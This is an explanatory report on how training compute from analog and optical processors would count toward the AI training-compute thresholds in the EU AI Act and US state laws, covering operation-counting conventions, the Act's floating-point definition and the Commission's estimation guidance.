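# Counting Analog and Optical Operations Toward AI Training-Compute Thresholds

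## How training compute is counted, and what changes on analog and optical hardware

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, authorities in the European Union and the United States have used it to identify the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers then take on extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The rules refer to "floating-point" or "integer or floating-point" operations, terms that fit the digital chips on which companies train large models today. Analog and optical processors can produce the same mathematical results with electric currents or light, without executing such operations one by one. Nobody is known to have used these processors for a training run near the legal thresholds, so how the rules would apply to one is a matter of interpretation.

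### Why lawmakers count operations

Before a model's release, regulators have little evidence of what it can do. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, and it treats training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

Heim and Koessler defend that choice in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Their argument rests on scaling laws, the observed regularities by which a language model's prediction error (its "loss") falls as training compute grows. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, from the planned size of the model and its training data, whereas capability tests need a model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024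 prices, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect small developers.

Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imperfect. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Sam McCandlish of the AI company Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 10^26 operations each, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, according to New York Times figures relayed by Parekh in *AI: AI Loops 101* (2026). McCandlish said only "most", so some Claude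 models may have exceeded 10^26, but a model can evidently advance the frontier while staying below that figure.

Loss is an alternative to operation counts as an early sign of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (the long first stage of training, on text), though it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss would have an advantage for analog and optical hardware because it describes the finished model rather than the machine that trained it. The rules in the table below all use operations instead.

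The EU figure comes from *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, and the oldest US figure comes from Executive Order 14110. Three law firms give the same number for the state laws: ZwillGen for California, Wiley for New York in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Skadden for Illinois in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Text | Threshold | Operations named |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | floating point |
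| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | integer or floating-point |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | integer or floating-point |
| New York RAISE Act (in effect from January 1, 2027) | 10^26 | integer or floating-point |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (signed July 2026) | 10^26 | integer or floating-point |

These are totals, not speeds. The abbreviations are easy to confuse. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of such laws, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second, while Heim and Koessler write FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the rate. In their example, an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 53,000 such chips would have to run nonstop for a week to reach the EU threshold.

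### From one multiplication to the 6PD rule

A floating-point number is a whole number of fixed precision scaled by an exponent. For example, 6.5 is 13 × 2^-1. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on such numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. The AI Act's definition is slightly broader. An integer operation is one arithmetic step on whole numbers stored digitally, as when a chip trains a model with 8-bit integers. Heim and Koessler are "agnostic" about which kind makes up training compute and refer only to operations. The US texts in the table name both kinds, while the EU threshold is stated only in floating-point operations.

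Most of the work in training a neural network is matrix-vector multiplication. To multiply a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1) by the vector (5, 2), a digital chip starts a running total at zero. It multiplies 2 by 5 and adds the 10, multiplies 3 by 2 and adds the 6, and stores 16. It then resets the total for the second row, multiplies 4 by 5 and adds the 20, multiplies 1 by 2 and adds the 2, and stores 22. The answer is (16, 22).

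Each multiplication followed by an addition is a multiply-accumulate, which by convention counts as two operations. The example has four multiply-accumulates, so it takes eight operations, and an N by N matrix takes 2N². The first addition in each row only adds to zero, and leaving those additions out would lower the example's count to six. For large matrices the difference is negligible, because it is only N operations out of 2N².

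The usual formula for a whole training run follows from this. A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, consists mainly of layers that multiply a vector by a matrix of adjustable weights, called parameters. A dense transformer uses every parameter to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. If P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, running the model forward over one token uses each parameter in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. That takes 2P operations per token and 2PD for the whole data set.

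Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, at about twice the forward pass. To see where the factor of two comes from, consider one layer that computes y = Wx from its input x. The backward pass arrives at this layer with g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, meaning a list of how much the loss would change if each element of y changed slightly. The chip then has two jobs:

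- It multiplies g by the transposed matrix Wᵀ. The result is the gradient with respect to the layer's input, its activations, which the preceding layer needs in order to continue. Every weight enters one multiply-accumulate, for another 2PD over the run.
- It multiplies each element of g by each element of x, which gives the gradient for each weight, and adds the products up over the tokens. That is again one multiplication and one addition per weight and token, or 2PD.

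The total is C ≈ 2PD + 2PD + 2PD = 6PD. A dense model with 100 billion parameters therefore passes 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. Since the three parts are equal, moving any one of them to analog hardware would take about a third of the arithmetic off the digital chips.

The rule is an approximation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) restates it and identifies what it leaves out, chiefly a term for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares tokens with one another. In the formulas of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, the ratio of this term to 2P is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. With a width of 4,096 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the term adds 2 percent. At the same width, with a context of 131,072 tokens, it is more than two and a half times what the rule counts, so the rule would badly understate that run's compute. Sources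 also differ on which activities belong in the total. Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2P operations per token instead of 6P.

### The same answer from currents and light

Analog hardware represents numbers as continuous physical quantities such as voltage, conductance or the intensity of light. The typical design for neural networks is an analog memory array, a grid of wires with a small adjustable resistive device at every crossing. *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) explains how the array computes using two laws. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its conductance times the voltage across it, which is a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that meet on a wire add up.

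In the small example, four devices have conductances of 2, 3, 4 and 1 microsiemens, one for each weight. The first input line carries 0.5 volts and the second 0.2 volts, representing 5 and 2. The devices holding 2 and 3 pass currents of 1.0 and 0.6 microamperes into one output wire, for a total of 1.6. Those holding 4 and 1 pass 2.0 and 0.2 into the other, for a total of 2.2. Each 0.1 microamperes represents one unit of the answer, so the outputs are 16 and 22. Both appear together once the circuit settles, and a larger grid also produces all its outputs in parallel. Much of the appeal is that the weights never move to a separate processor, since moving data takes time and energy on digital chips.

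*In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) describes a design in which an input sets the duration of a voltage pulse, not its height. For training, an array can also run in the other direction. *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (2023) describes swapping the roles of input and output so that the same devices multiply by Wᵀ, which is the activation-gradient part of the 6PD rule.

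Light can also multiply a matrix by a vector. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor built from a display, lenses and a modulator, a panel whose pixels let through an adjustable share of the light. In the small example, the display would show the input vector twice, once for each matrix row, as pixels of brightness 5 and 2. Each beam then crosses a modulator pixel that transmits a fraction proportional to the weight, say 0.2 and 0.3 for the first row and 0.4 and 0.1 for the second. A lens focuses each row's light onto a detector, giving 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 for the first row and 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 for the second. Multiplying by ten gives (16, 22) again. The apparatus performed up to 505,521 such multiplications in a single pass of light. Because brightness cannot be negative, the team shifted and rescaled signed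 numbers. They used the machine to run a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with a digital processor doing the steps between the layers.

It is debatable whether the array or the lens performed eight operations. One argument for counting them is that four devices each carried a current equal to one of the products, and two wires each carried a sum. But no circuit executed an instruction to multiply, and none of the four products was ever stored as a number. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, have no doubt that analog machines compute, because they manipulate physical representations of variables. However, the digital notion of an operation comes from running instructions in sequence, and analog machines have no memory from which to fetch instructions.

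Theorists measure the effort of one idealized class of continuous machines, those that solve polynomial differential equations, by the length of the curve that the machine's state traces on the way to a solution. Ulmann and colleagues explain that elapsed time would be a poor measure because an engineer can always reach the same solution faster by rescaling time. Curve length matches digital running time only up to a polynomial factor, which is close enough for complexity theory but too imprecise to determine whether a run falls just below or just above 10^26 operations.

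### Converters, noise and precision

The rest of the computer is digital, so numbers must be converted to analog form and back. A digital-to-analog converter turns a stored input into a voltage or a brightness, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the resulting current into a stored number. In *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), the inputs start as floating-point values, typically 16 bits long. The input converter rounds them to integers of a few bits, each representing one analog level. The array then works on continuous quantities, and the output converter rounds the results again. A multiplication can therefore have inputs that start in floating point and are converted to integers, but take place in neither format. In the photonic design that *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) studies, inputs have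 8 bits and weights have between 4 and 8, which keeps the overhead of conversion down.

Besides rounding, errors arise because engineers cannot set a conductance exactly, devices vary and drift over time, and every measurement contains noise. Researchers usually express the combined error as effective precision, the number of bits that would give a digital result of similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured an error of about 6 percent with extremely dim light, which corresponds to 4 bits, and about 0.2 percent with brighter light, which corresponds to roughly 9 bits. *Digital-analog hybrid matrix multiplication processor for optical neural networks* (2024) puts the typical precision of optical networks at around 4 bits.

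Lower precision makes each digital operation simpler but does not reduce the number needed. A digital chip working at 4-bit accuracy would still need 2N² operations for an N by N matrix, and none of the thresholds in the table weights operations by precision. Precision does affect which kind of digital arithmetic the analog result resembles. A 4-bit result is most naturally compared with small-integer arithmetic, which could matter under a rule that mentions only floating point.

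Conversion also takes energy and chip area. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall", the point at which analog-to-digital conversion uses more of both than the analog computation it serves. An ideal machine would keep its intermediate results analog and convert only at the end, but then errors build up from layer to layer. Training is even harder because analog circuitry distorts the gradients in the backward pass. Computing activations and their derivatives digitally remedies this, but it requires converters between every pair of layers.

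### Three possible counts

A developer could defensibly report at least three different numbers for a hybrid training run, in which analog or optical hardware does some of the calculations and digital chips do the rest. The equivalent-operation count is the number of operations a digital chip would need for the same calculations. The digital-only count includes only the operations that digital circuits executed and counts the analog part as zero. The conversion count treats each value that crosses between the analog and digital parts as one operation.

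For one multiplication by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the equivalent-operation count is 2 × 4,096² = 33,554,432, or about 3.4×10^7. The digital-only count inside the array is zero. The outputs require 4,096 conversions, and the inputs add another 4,096 if the developer counts both directions. The equivalent-operation count is 8,192 times the number of output conversions, and this ratio would double for a matrix twice as wide.

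That assumes a single array large enough for the whole matrix. Practical arrays are limited in size, as Ulmann and colleagues point out, and engineers have to split large matrices among several. With arrays of 512 by 512 the example needs 64 of them. Each of the 4,096 results then arrives in eight pieces, and if digital circuits add the pieces together, the figures change:

| Count | One 4,096 by 4,096 array | Sixty-four 512 by 512 arrays |
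|---|---|---|
| Equivalent-operation | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| Digital-only | 0 | 28,672 |
| Conversion (outputs only) | 4,096 | 32,768 |

The mathematics is the same in both columns, and so is the resulting model, apart from noise. Only the equivalent-operation count reflects this, so it best fits the purpose of a threshold. It is also the easiest to calculate, because 6PD requires no knowledge of the hardware. Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time, as in the A100 example, does not avoid choosing what to count, because an operations-per-second rating for an analog array would already be an equivalent figure.

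The other two counts also have advantages. A digital-only count is closest to the ordinary meaning of "floating-point operations", though a developer could lower it a great deal without making the model less capable. Conversions are physical events that use energy and that an engineer can count, but their number depends on the size of the arrays. No threshold text found so far mentions analog or optical hardware, and the definitions behind the table don't specify which of the three counts to use.

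## The EU AI Act's 10^25 threshold and its definition of a floating-point operation

The AI Act states its threshold only in floating-point operations, and lawyers could apply its definition of that term to an analog multiplication in more than one way. The choice between these readings may have limited consequences, because the operation count has a smaller role in the Act than the prominence of the 10^25 figure suggests.

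### What the count triggers

Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if the computation used to train it, "measured in floating point operations", is greater than 10^25.

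The developer therefore bears the burden of proof when the count is above the threshold. A lower count does not exempt the developer, because a model that equals the best models on benchmarks meets the test regardless of its training compute.

Under *Article 52*, a provider, meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, they will often know before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risk. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission also keeps a public list of models with this classification.

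These arguments have to concern the model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that companies contest the classification with evidence about capabilities. A developer could not rebut the presumption by showing that analog arrays did most of the multiplications, because that is not evidence of what the model can do. The hardware matters one step earlier, in deciding whether the presumption arises.

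Strictly speaking, the duty to notify depends on the capability condition, not on the number of operations. The developer of a partly analog model that matches the most advanced models would have to notify even if it could justify counting the analog part as zero. The number still matters a lot in practice, because a company can easily tell that it has passed 10^25 operations, while both the company and the regulator would find it much harder to establish that a new model matches the most advanced ones.

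### Article 3(67) phrase by phrase

Point 67 of the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". It describes these as real numbers that computers typically store as a whole number of fixed precision with an exponent. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025) refer to this definition when they restate the 10^25 threshold, so the two provisions should be read together.

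The Act's definition covers "any mathematical operation or assignment". An assignment stores a value under a name in a program. Engineers normally don't count assignments, and including them would change the totals even for ordinary chips. In the introduction's two-by-two example, the chip performed eight arithmetic steps, set its running total to zero twice and stored two answers, which makes twelve operations. A strict reader could add four more, because each addition also overwrote the running total. Zeroing and storing hardly matter for a large matrix, but counting every overwrite raises the total from 2N² to 3N². A run of 7×10^24 operations by the usual convention would then exceed 10^25.

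The term "mathematical operation" is just as open to interpretation. Multiplying two numbers and multiplying a matrix by a vector each count as one operation, and the clause doesn't require using the smallest possible unit.

The definition covers operations "involving" floating-point numbers. This is looser than "on" or "between", which would have required the operands themselves to be floating-point numbers. "Involving" clearly covers a mixed step, such as multiplying a floating-point number by an integer. The main textual problem for analog hardware is whether it also covers a step that begins and ends with floating-point numbers but passes through something else in between.

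The Act's definition describes floating-point numbers by their values, as a subset of the real numbers, and gives the storage format only as how they are "typically represented on computers". Taken literally, the subset includes the number 5, because it equals 5 × 2^0, even when a chip stores it as an 8-bit integer. One could also argue that "typically" allows other representations, such as a voltage.

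That last step seems to go too far. A current in a real circuit can take any value within its range, so it isn't limited to the subset until a converter rounds it. And if any physical quantity that represents a number qualified, the words "floating-point" would exclude almost nothing.

### Whether an analog multiplication qualifies

On a broad reading of "involving", a calculation involves floating-point numbers if its inputs and outputs are in floating point. In the mixture-of-experts design described earlier, the inputs are in floating point until a converter rounds them for the array. If the machine also stores the converted results in floating point, the step starts and ends with floating-point numbers, and it is natural enough to say that it involved them. The array also computes the same equation, y = Wx, as a digital chip it replaces.

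Under the narrow reading, only the digital steps before and after the multiplication, such as rescaling inputs and outputs, count as floating-point operations, because only they involve floating-point numbers. The multiplication itself involves only a voltage, a conductance and a current, or a beam of light and a panel that dims it. None of these has a fixed precision or an exponent.

Adopting the broad reading does not yet produce a number, because the elastic terms "mathematical operation" and "assignment" come back into play. For a single array that multiplies a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a vector, the possibilities are far apart:

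| What counts as an operation | Operations in the array |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because currents are not floating-point numbers (narrow reading) | 0 |
| The matrix-vector multiplication as a whole | 1 |
| Each result stored as a floating-point number | 4,096 |
| Each multiplication and each addition | 33,554,432 |

If a run that needed 10^25 operations on digital chips consisted entirely of such multiplications, counting each as one operation would give about 3×10^17. This count is formally compatible with the broad reading, but it would put the run far below the threshold. The third row resembles the conversion count, so the word "assignment" gives that count slight support. The last row is the equivalent-operation count. Under the broad reading, it has the strongest case of the four, because developers already count digital matrix multiplications this way and the Act gives no reason to change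 the unit when the hardware changes. But this argument rests on practice, and the clause itself does not require this count.

Integer training is a problem for the definition even on digital hardware. If a developer keeps weights, activations and gradients as integers throughout, no step takes in or produces a floating-point number, so even the broad reading does not cover the run. Only the argument that a number such as 5 belongs to the Act's subset of real numbers, however a chip stores it, would bring the run under the definition. If that argument fails, a developer could train a model of any size on ordinary digital chips without triggering the presumption, by choosing a different number format.

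A more common arrangement rounds floating-point values to integers, multiplies them, and converts the results back to floating point. This has the same structure as the analog array, but with integer circuits instead of currents. Anyone who excludes the array because the numbers leave floating-point format partway through has to exclude the integer circuits too. That is hard to accept, which is perhaps the best reason to prefer the broad reading.

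When the EU adopted its Act in June 2024, US Executive Order 14110 already named integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so the EU could have used the wider wording. This is only weak evidence that the EU left integers out on purpose, because a foreign order is not a usual guide to EU law and nothing in recital 111 suggests that intention.

### Weighing wording, context and purpose

EU lawyers interpret a provision by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and its purpose. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a legal study for the Commission, applies these methods to a different part of the rules for general-purpose models. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect.

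The ordinary meaning of "floating-point operation" tends to support the narrow reading. Few engineers would say that a lens executes floating-point operations, and the team behind the optical processor described earlier reported the processor's work as multiplications.

The surrounding text gives more support to the broad reading. Article 51(2) sets a threshold for "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and floating-point operations are the unit of measurement. A unit can measure something that does not contain it, as horsepower does for a car engine. By the same logic, one can express the computation done by an analog array as the number of floating-point operations that would accomplish it. The obvious reply is that Article 3(67) defines an operation as an event, so a count of operations the array never performed is an estimate of something else.

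Both sides can also use Article 51(3), which directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of technological developments, such as "increased hardware efficiency". Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that the legislators foresaw changes in hardware and provided a procedure for them, so the definition need not be broadened. However, greater efficiency normally means more operations for the same money or energy. Hardware that produces the answer without executing countable operations is a different kind of change, and raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold would not address it.

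The threshold's purpose provides the clearest support for the broad reading. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, a non-binding introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, includes all computation used in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". This criterion concerns the computation's purpose and does not mention the machine that performs it. Under the recital, thresholds should also be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. The European Commission describes the threshold as a way "to capture the most advanced models" in its questions and answers on general-purpose models. Of the three counts in the introduction, only the equivalent-operation count gives the same figure to two runs that produce practically the same model, and only the broad reading allows that count.

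The argument from purpose has limits, though, because companies face fines under these rules and should be able to tell from the text what it requires of them. If a developer read "floating-point operation" as an engineer would and counted what its digital chips executed, it could fairly complain if a regulator later counted analog currents as operations. The table above shows that even a developer who accepts that the analog part counts cannot derive a figure from the definition alone, which strengthens the complaint.

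On balance, the broad reading, which counts equivalent operations, is the better interpretation for hybrid training runs whose analog steps begin and end in floating point. It is weaker for a machine that combines analog arrays with purely integer digital circuits, where only the argument about the subset of real numbers supports it. This remains an interpretation, and no court is known to have ruled on how the definition applies to analog or optical hardware.

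### Designation when the count is in dispute

The Commission does not need to win that argument to bring a model into the category. Article 52(4) allows it to designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act, reproduces in full:

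- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- the amount of computation used for training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including autonomy and access to tools;
- reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model;
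- the number of registered end users.

Even the computation criterion does not require a FLOP count. The Commission may use floating-point operations or "a combination of other variables", and the annex lists the estimated cost, time and energy consumption of the training as examples. This wording fits the earlier horsepower argument because it treats operations and energy as different indications of one underlying quantity. But it also shows that the drafters knew how to allow for other measures, which they did not do in Article 51(2).

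Cost, time and energy are poor substitutes for counting operations on analog hardware. Developers build such machines because they should need less time and energy for the same calculation. If an array used a tenth of the energy of a digital chip for the same work, an official who converted its energy use into operations at the digital rate would find only a tenth of the computation. This error favors the developer and grows as the hardware becomes more efficient.

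Parameter and token counts work much better. They are the P and D in the 6PD rule, so an official can use them to work out the equivalent-operation count of a dense model, whatever hardware trained it. The Commission could cite both figures under their own headings in Annex XIII without mentioning floating-point operations. It could also add benchmark results, which don't depend on the hardware either.

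Recital 111 supports this use of the power. It describes designation as a complement to the threshold, for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models the threshold captures. A hybrid model that falls below 10^25 only because of how its developer counted operations seems a fair example.

Designation is still a weaker tool than the presumption. Under the presumption, the provider has to show that its model poses no systemic risk, whereas to designate a model the Commission has to make the case itself from the criteria in the annex. The Commission also has to know that the model exists, and it may not find out until the model reaches the market if the developer believes its operation count is below the threshold and sends no notification. The provider can request a reassessment six months after designation if it gives new, objective and detailed reasons, and must wait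 another six months to ask again if the Commission maintains its decision.

Laboratory work may fall outside both routes, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The first large hybrid runs could well be experiments of this kind. The exclusion would be of little use to a company training a model for sale, since the duty to notify can begin as soon as the company knows the model will meet the condition.

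### The Digital Omnibus and the position since August 2026

The EU's first large-scale amendment to the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Article 3(67), Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. The regulation, dated July 8, 2026, mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and eases the burden on smaller companies. In Article 3, it rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds two definitions of company size. It entered into force on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Commission's consolidated text of that date still sets the presumption at 10^25.

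The Omnibus restates Article 97, which governs delegated acts, the measures by which the Commission changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission's power to amend the thresholds runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Either can also block an individual act within three months, and can extend that period by another three.

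The Commission's powers listed in Article 97 include those in Article 51(3), on thresholds and indicators, and Article 52(4), on the criteria in Annex XIII, but none to amend Article 3, which defines a floating-point operation. In response to analog hardware, the Commission could therefore change the 10^25 threshold, supplement it with another indicator, or add equivalent operations to the annex. Changing the definition would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

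No delegated act changing the threshold is known as of early December 2026, despite more than a year of pressure for one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare their own companies. By February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year and left work on the systemic-risk criteria for later, according to an internal note summarized in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. This debate is about the size of the number, and although a higher threshold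 would make fewer runs subject to the presumption, it would not settle the disagreement about what to count.

Providers that get the answer wrong can now be fined. They have had to comply since August 2, 2025, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that this first stage excluded fines for providers of general-purpose models. Those fines became available on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and have a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

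A developer that relies on the narrow reading and sends no notification now risks a penalty if the Commission disagrees. The cautious course is to notify based on the equivalent-operation count, disclose the digital-only count beside it, and argue separately about the model's capabilities. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. A company planning a hybrid run could also use such a dialogue to settle the counting method before training.

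## The Commission's guidance on estimating training compute

The AI Act does not specify whether one operation is a single addition, a stored result or a whole matrix multiplication. Developers who need a figure can use the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (C(2025) 5045, July 18, 2025). The annex explains which computation to count and gives two ways to estimate the total, one based on the hardware and the other on the model. The two estimates should roughly agree on digital chips, but only the model-based method works on analog or optical hardware without an extra assumption.

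The annex also matters well below 10^25 operations. The Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. General-purpose models are subject to the basic documentation and copyright duties. A hybrid training run could reach 10^23 without coming near 10^25. But a disputed count would matter less at 10^23 than at 10^25, because the lower criterion is only indicative. A model trained with fewer operations still falls under the rules if it is general and capable enough.

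### What belongs in the total

As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and in particular anything that contributes directly to updating its parameters. The annex applies this rule to several common activities:

| Activity | Part of the cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Computation that directly contributes to parameter updates | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes |
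| Training models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Not required |
| Exploratory research, and failed data experiments whose results the developer discards | Not required |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another | Not required |
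| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Not required |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | Not required |

The compute used to generate synthetic data can count even if the data is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it should include the compute for generating all 100, because it needed them all to make the selection.

These lists include or exclude computation based on its purpose. An analog array that multiplies activations by weights during training contributes to the parameter updates as much as a digital chip would, and no exclusion is based on hardware type. This supports counting the analog operations, but only indirectly, since the lists include no method for converting them to floating-point operations.

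Some activities specific to analog hardware are harder to classify. Measuring how far an array's conductances have drifted looks like a diagnostic process, which developers may leave out of the estimate. If engineers run each multiplication four times and average the results to reduce noise, the repetitions resemble recomputed activations because they produce no new quantity. But they also make the gradients more accurate, which may improve the model, so the exclusion for recomputed activations fits them less well.

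### Estimating from chips and hours

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of GPUs "or other hardware units", L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak performance of each in floating-point operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that they achieve. (N here has nothing to do with the size of a matrix.)

The annex calculates this for Model H, an unnamed language model with a billion parameters whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 1.33×10^9 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and a utilisation of 50 percent, and estimates a total of 6.5×10^23 operations.

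The utilisation figure is a guess, and perhaps a poor one. By the 6PD rule, a dense model with a billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times as many as any other model in the annex's examples. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation in language-model training between 20 and 60 percent. Even 20 percent would imply about 44 trillion tokens for Model H. The annex gives no token count for it, so it is hard to tell whether utilisation was very low or the GPU hours included work that 6PD leaves out. The method can be far off even for a standard chip with a published peak speed.

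N and L are fairly easy to apply to an analog unit. The phrase "other hardware units" is broad enough to include an analog array or an optical processor, and its running time can be measured in the same way as a GPU's. H is harder to apply because an analog array has no speed in floating-point operations per second unless someone assigns it one.

Imagine 10,000 arrays, each of which multiplies a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a vector every 100 nanoseconds. They run for 100 days at 50 percent utilisation. The total then depends almost entirely on what the developer enters for H:

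| What H counts | H per array, per second | C |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent digital operations | 3.4×10^14 | 1.4×10^25 |
| Output conversions | 4.1×10^10 | 1.8×10^21 |
| Digital operations inside the array | 0 | 0 |

The first total is above the systemic-risk threshold, while the second is below even the 10^23 criterion. Only the first uses H as the annex does for GPUs, to measure how much of the model's arithmetic a unit can do per second. But the annex has no rule for converting an analog device's speed into this measure.

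Utilisation depends on H, because it is a fraction of the peak. How much this matters depends on how the developer measures it. Erben and colleagues describe the usual measure as the number of tokens the machines actually process per second, divided by the number they could process at peak speed. If T is the actual number and P is the number of parameters, training needs about 6PT operations per second, so U = 6PT / (N · H). Putting this into the formula gives

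C = N · L · H · 6PT / (N · H) = 6P · T · L = 6PD,

because tokens per second times seconds is the number of training tokens, D. H cancels out. A developer could enter any positive value for an analog array's peak speed and get the same total, provided it used the same value to work out utilisation. In that case the hardware-based method is simply the 6PD rule with extra steps.

H does not cancel if the developer instead defines utilisation as the share of time the array is busy. An array can be busy while partly empty. A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix occupies only 54 percent of the devices in a 4,096 by 4,096 array, so busy time would overstate the useful work by almost a factor of two. It would also count the four noise-reducing repetitions as four multiplications.

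When a machine mixes types of unit, such as GPUs and analog arrays, the annex prescribes an average H weighted by the number of units of each type, but only one average U. Suppose a machine has 1,000 GPUs, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, that run at 40 percent, and 1,000 arrays, each with an equivalent peak of 3×10^14, that run at 80 percent. Together they achieve 6.4×10^17 operations per second. If the developer combines the weighted H with a simple average utilisation of 60 percent, it gets 7.8×10^17, which is 22 percent too high. The guidelines allow providers to avoid this error by estimating each type separately and adding the results.

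### Estimating from the model

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes through the model during training by the number of operations in a full pass, forward and backward. For large dense transformers, the annex simplifies this to 6PD. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12 ≈ 7.5×10^22.

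No part of this calculation depends on the machine, so the method gives the equivalent-operation count.

The guidance also narrows down what an operation is, because its factor of 6 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations and doesn't count assignments. Of the possible counts for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix-vector multiplication under the Act's definition, only 33,554,432 is consistent with that factor.

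Counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations is common but not universal. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, warns that some software tools count it as one, because chips often execute it as a single instruction. Epoch AI counts two, as GPU makers do in their peak speeds. A developer that uses an analog manufacturer's speed rating would have to check which convention the rating follows.

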